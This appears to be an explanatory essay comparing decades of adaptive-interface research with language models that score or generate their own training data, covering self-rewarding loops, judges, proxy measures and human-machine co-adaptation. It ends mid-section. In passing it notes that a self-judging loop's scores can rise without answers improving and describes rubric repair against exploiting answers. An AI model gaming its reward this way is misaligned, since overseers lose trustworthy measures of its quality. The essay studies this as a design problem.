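# Lessons from Adaptive Interface Research for Language Models That Shape Their Own Training

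## What are self-regulating interfaces and self-training language models?

An adaptive interface is a user interface that changes itself based on what it records or infers about its user. Researchers have built such interfaces since the early 1980s, and a few of these systems also checked whether their changes helped. A self-training language model is a newer kind of program that writes text and supplies some of the scores, criticisms or examples it then learns from. Both kinds of system change their own behaviour using evidence they have partly produced themselves. Interface researchers found early on that this could lead to systems that would not settle and users who could not tell why the screen had changed. What they learned may also apply to language models, but nobody appears to have worked through the comparison.

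A menu that reorders itself is one of the simplest adaptive interfaces. *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989) tested one with 63 people, in which the most frequently selected items always moved to the top. To do this, a program only has to count how often each item is selected and sort the list by those counts.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop built around Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. A separate, fixed model writes a new prompt (a question or request), and the model in training writes four different answers to it. The model in training then scores each answer out of five three times, and the loop averages those scores. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a pair, unless the averages are equal, in which case the loop discards them. Training on many such pairs makes the model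 more likely to write answers like the better ones. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round.

The program controls how the reordering menu changes, but many interfaces leave such changes to the user, through settings or custom toolbars. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere call an interface adaptive when the system controls the change, adaptable when the user does, and mixed-initiative when the two share control. They built adaptive and adaptable versions of the same menu, each with a top section of up to four items above a dividing line. In the adaptable version, the user moved items into or out of the top section with arrow buttons. In the adaptive version, a fixed procedure filled the section with two frequently used items and two recently used ones. When the user picked an item from below the line, it took one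 of the recent places. To make room, the procedure compared the less recently used of the two recent items with the less used of the two frequent items. If the user had picked that recent item less often, it dropped below the line. Otherwise, the frequent item dropped and the recent item took its place.

*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2007) adds that a system is user-adaptive only if it involves some learning, inference or decision making about the individual user. An option that the user turns on by ticking a box does not count, however much it changes the system.

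The argument for letting the program make changes is mainly that it saves users effort. Users have to learn how to customise an interface, and Benyon and Murray point out in *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design* that specifying a macro is close to programming. But people also expect an interface to stay the same. If a program adapts just when its user has got used to the last arrangement, the user and system can keep adjusting to each other without ever settling, a problem this literature calls hunting.

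### The parts of an adaptive system

Benyon and Murray examined help systems, tutoring programs, natural-language front ends and other software that adapted to people. They argued that all of these systems shared one architecture under different names. This architecture consists of a user model, a domain model and an interaction model.

The user model is what the system represents as true of the user and relies on when it adapts. A personnel database is not a user model if the interface never uses it, however much it holds about someone. A designer's unstated assumptions, such as that users can type, are not a user model either, because the program has no access to them. Benyon and Murray divide the user model into what the user seems to know about the application (the "student model"), psychological traits that change slowly if at all, and a profile of background and interests.

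The domain model describes as much of the application as the adaptation needs. It has three levels, which Benyon and Murray illustrate with the Unix command *rm*. On the physical level, typing "rm foo" removes the file foo. On the logical level, *rm* is a command that removes files. On the task level, it is a way to free up space. A system whose domain model stops at the physical level can do little more than rearrange the screen, but one with a task-level description can hide whole functions from a beginner.

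The interaction model connects the two. It consists of a dialogue record and a knowledge base. The dialogue record is a trace of keystrokes, mouse clicks, timings and system messages. The knowledge base holds the rules for drawing inferences from the record, making changes and, in some systems, evaluating their results.

Their worked example is a university database that clerks would use regularly and that managers and administrators would use rarely and without training. In trials most people did better typing commands, but a minority did better with menus. This minority used computers infrequently, had little experience of command languages and scored low on a test of spatial ability. The finished system could not practically give each manager a spatial test, but it could count errors. In the trials, everyone who made more than one error in twelve tasks with the command interface belonged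 to the low-scoring, inexperienced group. So the dialogue record logs errors and completed tasks, the knowledge base infers spatial ability from them, the user model stores the inference, and the system offers commands or menus accordingly. The domain model needs only four entries: tasks completed, errors made, average time per task, and which interface is on the screen.

### Four levels of adaptivity

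That database doesn't check whether the switch to menus helped. Benyon and Murray explain that nobody required it to be self-regulating. They take the term from Browne, Totterdell and Norman, who sorted adaptive systems into four levels. These levels came out of the large Adaptive Intelligent Dialogues project, which Browne's book *Adaptive User Interfaces* (1990) covers.

A *simple adaptive* system changes its output when its input changes, following a rule the designer built in. It needs a dialogue record and a mechanism for adapting, but not explicit models of the user or the application. The reordering menu is an example. It keeps promoting the most-used item whether or not this helps anyone find things faster.

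A *self-regulating* system monitors the effects of each change it makes, and keeps or alters the change accordingly. It works by trial and error on the real user. This requires several things the menu lacks: a history of the interaction or at least immediate feedback, a way to infer from raw events how the user's task is going, and an evaluation mechanism that chooses among several possible outputs. The system also needs a representation of its own purpose to measure success against. The database would reach this level if it kept counting errors after introducing the menus, and restored the commands when the count failed to fall. Trevellyan and Browne described a working system of this kind in *A self-regulating adaptive system* (1987).

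*Self-mediating* systems test a change on a model of the interaction before making it for real users. This requires a model of the user good enough to predict how that user would respond, and a way of judging the predicted outcome. *Adaptive Systems* (Benyon, 1993) adds that the domain model has to spell out the reasoning behind the adaptations, because the system needs it to run the test. A self-mediating database would estimate how many errors a particular manager would make with menus, and switch to them only if the estimate was lower than with the current interface.

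At all of these levels, the models stay as the designer built them, but a *self-modifying* system can change them. Benyon describes the extra component as meta-rules, which add, alter or delete other rules in the knowledge base. He considers a system more sophisticated still if it can amend the user and domain models. Such a database might move the threshold of one error in twelve tasks if it sorted people badly, or stop using spatial ability altogether.

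The higher a system is on the scale, the more of its design and testing the designer leaves to it, and the more it costs. Benyon and Murray see little point in self-modification where the context of use will never change.

### How training changes a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities, and Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion of them. Training a model changes its weights. A conversation with a finished model normally does not change them, so a correction the model makes in one chat does not carry over to other people's chats.

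In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides later training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

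Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that says how good an answer is. The model writes answers, something scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the aim for a single question and answer as maximising

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)]

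where θ stands for the weights, q for a question, a for an answer that the model samples, and R for the reward. E means the average over questions and sampled answers. In practice the update weighs each answer by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than some baseline. A widely used method called GRPO takes the baseline from a group of answers to the same question: it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the two in the middle contribute nothing.

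The source of R matters. For arithmetic or code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests, which gives a measure of success that the model being trained neither produces nor can influence. No such program exists for essays, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences. In the standard procedure, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the reward model is then frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while it is used to train the language model.

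Preference optimisation can work without a reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model in training with a reference copy from before the update. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the copy, compared with the rejected one. The mathematics does not require a person to choose the preferred answer, so a program can do it. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model's own scores are used to choose.

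A language model that scores or accepts answers is a judge. It may be the model in training or a different one, and it can be just an ordinary model with marking instructions in its prompt. Under Yuan and colleagues' instructions, the judge adds one point if the answer is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. A judge's verdicts are not guaranteed to be sound, but Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators whose verdicts are, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

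### Three self-training loops

In a self-training loop, a model is trained repeatedly and supplies some of the scores, critiques or data it learns from. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that self-improvement run without people annotating or correcting along the way, and that each round build on the one before. They allow another model to teach the model or grade its answers. Many of these loops follow a pattern that *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as generate-then-filter: the model writes several candidates, a filter selects which to keep, and those become training data.

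In self-rewarding, the model's own judgments of its answers serve as the reward. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) describes one set of weights acting in turn as answer generator and reward generator. The judgment can be a probability rather than a written score. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to answer y after prompt x, so more probable answers get higher rewards.

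In self-critique, a model writes a draft, describes its faults in words and revises it. Chen and colleagues trace this cycle to two systems from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, and classify it as improvement in deployment. The model's weights stay frozen, and the better draft is lost when the session ends. The cycle becomes a self-training loop only when the revisions are added to the training data. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, the model criticises its drafts against a written list of principles, rewrites them, and then learns from the rewritten versions.

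With self-generated data, the model writes its own training material. In STaR, an early example, the model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, then trains only on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Other loops generate the problems too. Chen and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which a Challenger and a Solver start from the same base model. The Challenger learns to set problems at the limit of the Solver's ability, without any human-written tasks.

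One system can combine several of these approaches. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, both writes and scores the answers in its own training pairs, so it is self-rewarding and also trains on self-generated data.

### Where the loops fall on the four levels

Browne, Totterdell and Norman devised their scale for interfaces. Applying it to training loops is an inference from the definitions, and no experiment supports it.

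A training loop with a fixed scoring rule resembles a self-regulating system. STaR is a clear case because every round applies the same test, which is whether the model's reasoning reached the known answer. After each change to the model, the loop tests its new answers, and those that pass determine the next change. RLHF with a frozen reward model also fits, though it is slightly self-mediating because it relies on predictions of what people would prefer rather than on their judgments at the time.

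The likeness is incomplete because a self-regulating interface evaluates each adaptation and can withdraw it, while a bare generate-then-filter loop scores individual answers without checking whether the last update to the weights helped. Yuan and colleagues added a separate check. To decide when to stop training, they saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare that copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's. This is the part of their set-up most like Browne's evaluation mechanism, although Claude 2 did the evaluating rather than the model in training.

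A loop that also retrains its judge resembles a self-modifying system, because the standard of success changes along with the behaviour, though some loops match better than others. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the marking instructions stay the same, but the model that interprets them changes. After the first round, its judging changes as a by-product, because the new training pairs contain answers and no judgments. This is less deliberate than Benyon's meta-rules. Meta-Rewarding, a successor that Yang, Fu and colleagues describe, comes closer because it adds a meta-judge, which compares the model's judgments with one another, and trains the judging role on the results. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) goes further and revises the written criteria. Its loop generates a rubric for each task, searches for answers that exploit the rubric's weaknesses,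 and repairs the rubric before the model trains on it. Testing the rubric beforehand also partly resembles the self-mediating level.

Chen and colleagues make much the same distinction in different terms. They call it bounded self-refinement when a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement when it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. They classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed as bounded. This distinction also reveals an ambiguity in the interface scale, since an evaluator can be fixed or external without being both. A frozen copy of the model, for example, is fixed but may well share the blind spots of the model it evaluates.

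The clearest difference between the two kinds of system is that an adaptive interface adapts to a user who is present, while a training loop may have no user. The interface's dialogue record can include the user's errors, slowdowns and decisions to turn the feature off. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, people contributed only at the start. They supplied 3,200 example answers, and rankings from which the researchers built 1,630 examples of how to score answers. After that, models wrote the prompts, answers and scores. Such a loop's closest equivalent to a user model is what the judge has learned about people's preferences, and no user is there to correct it. Without a user, the loop has to find another source for the evidence of success that a self-regulating interface gets from behaviour it did not generate, or do without that evidence.

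## How did an adaptive interface judge whether its own changes helped?

An adaptive interface can use what its user does next as evidence of whether a change helped. Some of the early work on this came from Adaptive Intelligent Dialogues (AID), a 1980s project in the Alvey programme, through which the British government funded computing research. The publisher of Browne's book on AID describes the project as one of the few large-scale adaptive interface projects in the world.

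One AID system was an adaptive front end to Telecom Gold, British Telecom's electronic mail service. Totterdell and Cooper reported on its design and evaluation in 1986. An informal *Annotated Bibliography* of interface research calls the work "a good attempt, but a negative result". According to these notes, the designers had simplified the system so much that people could not do any work with it, and its wrong inferences about them got in their way. The compiler thought the team did not yet know how to infer people's plans from their actions, or how to write effective help messages. One reader's notes are weak evidence, but the failure they describe is plausible for a system that acts on its inferences without checking them.

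Trevellyan and Browne's *A self-regulating adaptive system* describes a system that checked its own changes. The paper starts from the idea that adaptation is purposeful, so a system that adapts its interface has objectives and can assess whether its changes are meeting them. Trevellyan and Browne presented their work as a demonstration that designers can build such systems. Building one does not by itself show that its assessments are right or that users do better because of them.

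Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, cite Trevellyan and Browne for the point that an adaptive mechanism may help novices but not experts, and add that it may even slow experts down. Since novices become experts, a change that passes its check in the first week may fail the same check two months later. A self-regulating system therefore has to keep measuring a change's effects after adopting it. For the same reason, Findlater and Gajos advise researchers to consider giving people time to practise with an interface before judging it.

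### The self-regulating cycle

Benyon and Murray's university database switched error-prone users from typed commands to menus. In their trials, 80% of users were faster and more accurate with commands, and 20% did significantly better with menus. The cycle below extends their design. Steps 2 to 4 follow the original, while the measurable target in step 1 and all of steps 5 and 6 are additions for illustration.

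1. The designer states the purpose in terms that the program can measure. Here, someone without training should be able to look up students and staff while making no more than one error in twelve tasks.
2. The program records the interaction, including errors and completed tasks.
3. It infers something about the user. Two errors in twelve tasks suggest low spatial ability and little experience with commands, and the user model stores that conclusion.
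4. It adapts, replacing the commands with menus.
5. It measures the effect by counting errors over the next twelve tasks.
6. If the user now makes one error or none, the menus stay. Otherwise, the program restores the commands or tries some other design.

Recording and inferring are separate steps because the raw record rarely contains anything labelled as an error. Benyon and Murray give the example of someone using a mouse-driven text editor who positions the cursor and then chooses "cut" without highlighting any text. The record shows two ordinary actions. A program can infer that the user has probably made a mistake only if it represents the need to highlight text before cutting it.

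The program also needs a representation of its own purpose, because the measurements alone don't determine which outcome is better. Suppose that after the switch to menus a user's errors fall from three to one, but the average task takes 55 seconds instead of 40. That may suit a manager who opens the database twice a year, but it may not suit a clerk who uses it all day. In a simpler adaptive system, the designer can make this judgment during testing and leave it out of the program. A self-regulating system has to make it during use, without the designer. Benyon and Murray therefore require such a system to represent its purpose at the task level of its domain model, the level that describes what the application is for.

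Researchers disagreed about which metrics to use. Browne, Totterdell and Norman thought adaptive systems needed their own metrics to keep their development under control. Benyon and Murray treated adaptivity as another usability question that researchers could answer with ordinary usability metrics. Ordinary metrics apply equally well to an interface that does not adapt, so researchers can use them to compare adaptive and non-adaptive interfaces.

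### When the measure is only a stand-in

Norcio and Stanley (1988), in *Adaptive Human-Computer Interfaces*, list command types, error rates and speed among the inputs from which a system can infer a user's expertise. A program can easily measure all of these, but people open a database to find something out. The error count is a proxy for whether they succeed, and a change can lower the count without helping them.

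Suppose a manager attempts twelve lookups in a week using commands and makes three errors. The system switches to menus. The manager finds them tedious, so the next week he or she attempts only four lookups, makes one error, and phones a clerk for everything else. A system that counts only errors will keep the menus because the count fell. But the manager's error rate is still one in four, and he or she now does a third as many lookups.

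Dividing errors by tasks would catch this case, but not a manager who gives up on the difficult queries and keeps the easy ones, because then the error rate does fall. The system could also track the number of completed tasks, which Benyon and Murray's domain model already includes, but that number might fall because the manager had less to look up that week. The phone calls to the clerk would show which had happened, but the system has no record of them. Benyon and Murray acknowledge that a dialogue record cannot include what people do away from the computer, such as reading a book.

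The switch to menus also changes what counts as an error. People can't mistype a command in a menu, so some errors disappear even if people still can't find what they want. Someone who searches the wrong menus and gives up may not produce any error messages. Similarly, if the judge in a self-training loop overrates some kinds of answer, scores can rise without the answers improving.

An interface that asks users whether a change helped may get an answer that conflicts with its measurements. *Personalizable Directories* (Witten, Greenberg and Cleary, 1983) recalls an experiment with PREDICT, a program that predicted users' next keystrokes from patterns in their earlier typing. A number of the subjects took longer to enter a piece of text with PREDICT than without it, yet an overwhelming majority said they liked it and thought it was speeding them up. The paper leaves open whether the objective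 measure or the subjects' preference deserves more attention. The designer of a self-regulating system has to decide this in advance, and so choose between withdrawing a feature that people want and keeping one that slows them down.

Some harms from an adaptation appear only in later work. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments with menus that copied or moved likely choices to a convenient place. When the predictions were accurate, people worked efficiently but were less aware of the functions they had not used. In a follow-up study, high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. A menu that measured only the speed of the current task would count the change as a success, and its record would not link the later difficulty to the adaptation. Researchers can measure awareness by asking people which features they recognise, but an interface that stopped to ask would interrupt the work it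 was supposed to speed up.

### What would have happened without the change?

Even with a good measure, the cycle above has a flaw, because it compares the same person before and after the switch. Errors may fall because the person has had more practice, or by chance, even if the switch didn't help.

Suppose a user averages one error in twelve tasks, with constant skill and independent errors. About 26% of this user's batches of twelve tasks will contain two or more errors by luck alone, and these bad batches will average about 2.3 errors. The batch after a bad one will still average one error. So if the system switches to menus after every bad batch, it will record a fall in errors of more than half on average and keep the menus, even if they make no difference.

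Comparing people who get the change with people who don't avoids this error. The AID project's book has a chapter by Totterdell and Boyle on evaluating adaptive systems. In any such evaluation, it is hard to decide what the non-adaptive version should be. Turning the adaptation off can leave a poor interface that nobody would have designed on purpose. Designing a good fixed interface is fairer, but the two versions may then differ in many ways besides adaptation.

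How much an adaptive interface appears to help can depend on which version it is compared with. If the comparison version of the database gives everyone commands, correct switching can help only the 20% of users who do better with menus. The same switching can help the other 80% when the comparison version gives everyone menus, so it will look far more effective. Benyon and Murray's designer also considers letting users choose their own interface, and an adaptive system that beats both fixed versions might still do no better than that.

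### The adaptive telephone directory

Witten and colleagues considered this comparison while designing an adaptive telephone directory, intended partly as a test case for such questions. They imagined a city directory with 250,000 entries and a sixteen-key keypad. The screen shows sixteen alphabetical ranges of names, and the user picks the one containing the name they want. The program divides that range into sixteen smaller ones, and the process repeats until one name remains. If the ranges are equal, finding any name takes at most five selections, because 16⁵ is more than 250,000.

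The adaptive version gives each name a probability of being the next one the user wants, and raises that probability for names the user has already looked up. It then chooses the ranges so that each has roughly the same total probability, rather than the same number of names. A name whose probability exceeds one in sixteen gets its own line on the first screen.

In one of their examples, the user has 100 "friends", meaning names looked up before. Each friend has a probability of 1/500, so together they account for a fifth of the total. The number of selections needed to reach a name with probability p is roughly

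k = −log p / log 16

which for a friend is about 2.2. With equal probabilities, the figure would be about 4.5 for every name. The other 249,900 names now share the remaining four-fifths, which raises their figure to just under 4.6. On paper, then, the directory halves the work of finding a friend and adds very little to the work of finding anyone else.

The program updates the friends' probabilities by keeping a weight for each friend, with all the weights adding up to one. When the user looks up an existing friend, the program multiplies every weight by α, a number slightly below one, and then adds 1 − α to that friend's weight. For instance, if α is 0.9 and there are four friends with weights of 0.25, the chosen friend's weight rises to 0.325 and the others fall to 0.225. If the user stops calling a friend, that friend's weight gradually shrinks, and the program eventually drops the friend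 from the list. New friends start with the average weight, so one lookup makes a name much easier to reach. The program also sets a minimum probability for everyone else, so that reaching an unfamiliar name never takes more selections than the designer allows.

The directory is adaptive but not self-regulating, because it does not check whether the user is finding names faster. Evaluation was the researchers' job, and they planned to compare the directory with a menu system that did not adapt, measuring keystroke times and error rates. They treated the time for each selection and the time to reach a name as separate questions. The distinction matters because people can memorise the route to a name in a fixed directory, while the adaptive one keeps changing its ranges, so people have to read them again. If adaptation halves the number of selections, the adaptive directory is slower overall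 only if each selection takes more than twice as long. Witten and colleagues worried that a display that was hard to scan would bias the comparison against adaptation, so they planned preliminary experiments to find the fastest display first. Norcio and Stanley point out that modelling a user also takes extra computation, which may slow the system's responses.

Greenberg and Witten (1984) then ran a pilot study of a directory of this kind, and published it in a journal the following year. They concluded that the interface could adapt successfully to every user, and offered this as evidence against general objections to adaptive user modelling. They also said that the system was highly constrained and that the result would not necessarily generalise to other interfaces. The *Annotated Bibliography* accepts that the directory improved performance, but criticises the journal article for claiming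 an improvement for each user while giving statistics only for the average. An average can improve while some people get worse, as one would expect if an adaptation helped novices and hindered experts.

Findlater and Gajos think that moving items around can work particularly well when it saves a lot of navigation, and they cite the directory as an example. An ordinary pull-down menu already shows all its items, so rearranging them saves much less. The directory's success is therefore good evidence for adaptation in deep menus but much weaker evidence for adaptation in general.

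### Testing the inference and the adaptation separately

Comparing an adaptive system with a non-adaptive one evaluates the system as a whole. If the adaptive database did no better than the fixed one, the program might have made wrong inferences about its users, or made correct ones but shown menus that did not help. The notes on the Telecom Gold front end mention both wrong inferences and ineffective help messages, and an overall score could not show how much each had contributed.

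Researchers later developed layered evaluation to deal with this. In the simplest form, they test whether the system infers the right things about its users, and then test separately whether the adaptation helps when those inferences are right.

Researchers could test the inference in the database by giving users a proper test of spatial ability and comparing the scores with what the program inferred from their errors. Benyon and Murray's trials partly test this inference, because their rule of more than one error produced no false alarms. But that result does not show how many of the low-scoring, inexperienced users made one error or none, and the rule would leave all of those users with the commands.

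To test the adaptation, researchers would use the proper test scores to decide who belongs in the menu group, then see whether those people do better with menus. Researchers had largely done this in the trials before the adaptive system existed, because they measured people's abilities directly and had them try both interfaces.

Other experiments show that a correct inference does not always help the user. In one study that Findlater and Gajos discuss, a program predicted which tools people would need and copied them to a separate part of the toolbar. People ignored helpful copies 7% to 19% of the time, perhaps because the copies appeared far from the tools' usual places. A better position might have fixed this, but better predictions would not have, since the program had already chosen the right tools.

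It is hard to vary the accuracy of an interface's predictions without changing anything else. Tsandilas and Schraefel compared three levels of accuracy in a list that highlighted the items a user would probably want. When a prediction was supposed to be wrong, their system highlighted a random set of items. Findlater and Gajos point out that this may also have made the less accurate versions seem less predictable, so it is unclear whether accuracy or predictability affected people's performance. Findlater and McGrenere later used the same sequence of selections in every condition. They ran one prediction procedure on it, then adjusted the predictions to reach the accuracy they wanted while keeping the procedure as predictable as they could.

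The database could pass both tests and still not work. Norcio and Stanley mention a concern that users may disguise their goals and preferences from a system that models them. If they do, an inference that was accurate in a trial could become less accurate in daily use. The tests also don't measure how much the switch itself disrupts users. Someone who does well with menus in a trial may do worse when menus suddenly replace the commands they have just begun to learn.

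## What made adaptive interfaces unstable, and what steadied them?

When menus replace commands that a user has just begun to learn, the user has to start again, and mistakes with the menus may lead the system to change the interface once more. This can start hunting, in which the user and system never settle. Benyon and Murray trace the idea to Innocent in 1982 and Edmonds in 1987.

Innocent's paper was also one of the first detailed descriptions of what an adaptive interface would need, so its warning came before there was much to measure. Benyon and Murray likewise treat hunting as a potential problem rather than an experimental finding. Later researchers measured parts of the problem. Some compared moving menus with fixed ones, and others recorded people and machines learning from each other. A small model makes their results easier to interpret.

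### Two learners closing a gap

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 describes ways of working with the university database, where 0 means entirely by menus and 10 means entirely by commands. Let u be the way the user is used to working, and s the way the system expects the user to work. At each step, the user closes a fraction a of the gap between them, and the system closes a fraction b:

u′ = u + a(s − u)

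s′ = s + b(u − s)

Subtracting u′ from s′ gives

s′ − u′ = (1 − a − b)(s − u)

so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. The gap shrinks if a + b is between 0 and 2. If the sum is below 1, the user and system approach each other steadily. If it is above 1, they overshoot and pass each other, so the gap changes sign at every step. If a and b both equal 1, each moves to exactly where the other just was, and they swap places for ever. The user has learned the commands by the time the system offers menus, then gets used to menus while the system switches back. This is hunting in its purest form.

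Where they meet depends on their starting positions, u₀ and s₀, and on how fast each of them moves. The quantity b·u + a·s never changes, because at each step the user's move adds ab(s − u) to it and the system's move subtracts the same amount. Once u and s are equal, this quantity is a + b times their shared position, which must therefore be

(b·u₀ + a·s₀) / (a + b)

If the user starts at 0 and the system at 10, different rates give these results:

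| User's rate (a) | System's rate (b) | Gap multiplied by | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 9.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | never |

With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the gap shrinks smoothly and is below 0.3 after ten steps. But the user has moved twice as far as the system, because the user learns twice as fast. The model doesn't represent where the user works best. If this user does better with menus, the loop has settled far from the right place, and a designer who checked only whether the gap had closed would miss the problem.

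### When people and machines learn from each other

Most experiments on mutual adaptation use interfaces that read muscle or brain signals. A program called a decoder turns these signals into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. The user learns to produce signals that the decoder handles well, while the decoder adjusts to the signals it receives.

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) simulated a human and a machine that both tried to reduce the same measure of error. At some settings the pair stalled or got out of sync. They converged quickly across a broad range of moderate learning rates for the machine, largely regardless of how fast the human learned. The researchers then had people control a cursor with distorted movements while the machine adapted too. Moderate machine rates again gave the best performance, and people rated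 them highest.

Müller and colleagues gave both learners the same goal, so their model cannot show what happens when the goals differ. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, gave people and machines separate goals that partly conflicted. Each participant moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action and on a hidden number chosen by the machine. The machine had a different quantity to minimise. Each of three groups of 20 people played against a different kind of machine.

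In one experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted its number to lower its cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people and machine ended up near the Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own action. At the fastest speed, they ended up near the outcome that game theory predicts when the human leads and the machine follows, which was better for the human. A machine that responds almost at once in effect lets the person choose both numbers. Similarly, in the two-learner model, a faster system settles closer to the user.

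Another machine adjusted its rule for responding rather than just its number. It multiplied the person's action by a set amount, tried two slightly different multipliers, and moved towards the one that gave it the better result. After several rounds, the game settled at the machine's best possible outcome, which was worse for the person. The participants were still choosing the best actions available to them under the machine's rule. Chasnov and colleagues also tested a machine that estimated the person's strategy and played its best reply, and this shifted the outcome in the person's favour. So a more sophisticated machine is not necessarily worse for the user.

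These games support the model's main warning, because the loop settled and left the person worse off. However, they were simple laboratory games, and the researchers had deliberately given the two sides different goals. A designer who wanted to help the user might create the same mismatch by accident, through a poor measure of success. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) similarly warns that adaptation can come to favour convenient proxies over a user's lasting goals. It also notes that changes to a decoder can alter how hard people work even when their performance hardly changes.

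Faster adaptation does not always help the user, however. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment by Madduri and colleagues in which people steered a cursor towards a moving target by tensing their forearms. *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article from the telecoms company Orange, adds that the experiment had fourteen participants and the decoder recalibrated every twenty seconds. People performed worse when each recalibration was more drastic, and their muscle use changed less than it did with the slower decoder.

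This seems to contradict the game in which the fastest machine was best for people. Noise is a plausible explanation. The machine in the game received exact data on what the person had done, whereas muscle signals fluctuate from moment to moment. A decoder that gives too much weight to the last twenty seconds will adapt partly to random fluctuations, and the user then has to learn a new decoder for no good reason.

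The finding about people's muscles is less secure than the finding about their performance. Madduri and colleagues estimated each person's strategy by fitting a linear relation between the state of the task, such as the positions of the cursor and target, and the person's muscle activity. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the decoder affects where the cursor goes, and therefore which situations the estimate covers, so a person's strategy can appear to change when only the decoder has changed. Waggoner also constructs a case in which one person's strategy changes and another's stays fixed, yet the estimates are identical. The measurements reflect the person and the decoder together, and cannot by themselves show which of them adapted. To address this, Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, independent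 of anything the person or decoder has done, and observing how the person responds.

It is also unclear whether the machine should keep adapting at all. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under the assumptions of its model, mutual adaptation cannot beat the best fixed decoder combined with ideal learning by the user. In the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, however, mutual adaptation worked better than adaptation by the user alone. These results can both be right, because a designer rarely knows the best fixed decoder in advance. Adaptation may be most useful for finding a good setting, which the system can then keep.

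Leaving the decoder alone also gives the user time to learn. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reports that the brain can compensate for some changes to a familiar decoder within tens to hundreds of attempts, but that learning to control a new one with a population of neurons takes several days. Once learned, the skill can come back after a break and resists interference. If the decoder changes substantially every day, the user may never have the chance to build that skill.

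### Menus that moved and menus that stayed put

Researchers can control what people have to select from a menu, so they can measure how moving the items affects performance. Mitchell and Shneiderman gave each participant twelve tasks with their reordering menu and twelve with a fixed one. In the first twelve tasks, people using the reordering menu were significantly slower than people using the fixed one. In the second twelve, the type of menu made no difference to performance. Even so, 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

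A menu sorted by frequency can be awkward even if its order never changes, because people cannot tell from an item's name where to look for it. In *Split Menus*, Sears and Shneiderman (1994) compared alphabetical, frequency-ordered and split menus, none of which changed during use. A split menu puts a few frequently used items in a section at the top and keeps the usual order within each section. The researchers analysed results from 36 people, who made 100 selections from each of nine 15-item menus.

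The results depended on where the popular items were in the alphabetical menu. When they were near the bottom, the average selection time over the last 25 selections was 1.67 seconds with alphabetical order, 1.52 with frequency order and 1.43 with the split menu. When they were already near the top, the times were 1.38, 1.55 and 1.39 seconds. So sorting by frequency could slow people down even when the items stayed in place. People also tended to rank the frequency-ordered menu last and the split menu first. Some of the dislike that Mitchell and Shneiderman found may therefore have come from the order of the items rather than their movement.

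A 1987 experiment by Somberg, which Sears and Shneiderman summarise, gives better evidence about the effect of moving menu items. Somberg compared a menu that kept every item in the same position with alphabetical, random and probability-ordered menus whose items changed position between selections. People were fastest with alphabetical or probability order at first, but after practice they were fastest with the fixed menu, presumably because they could remember where things were.

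Sears and Shneiderman's timings give a rough idea of what that memory is worth. In their alphabetical menus, selecting a frequently used item took about

0.95 + 0.20 log₂(position) seconds

while selecting a rarely used one took about

1.34 + 0.042 × position seconds

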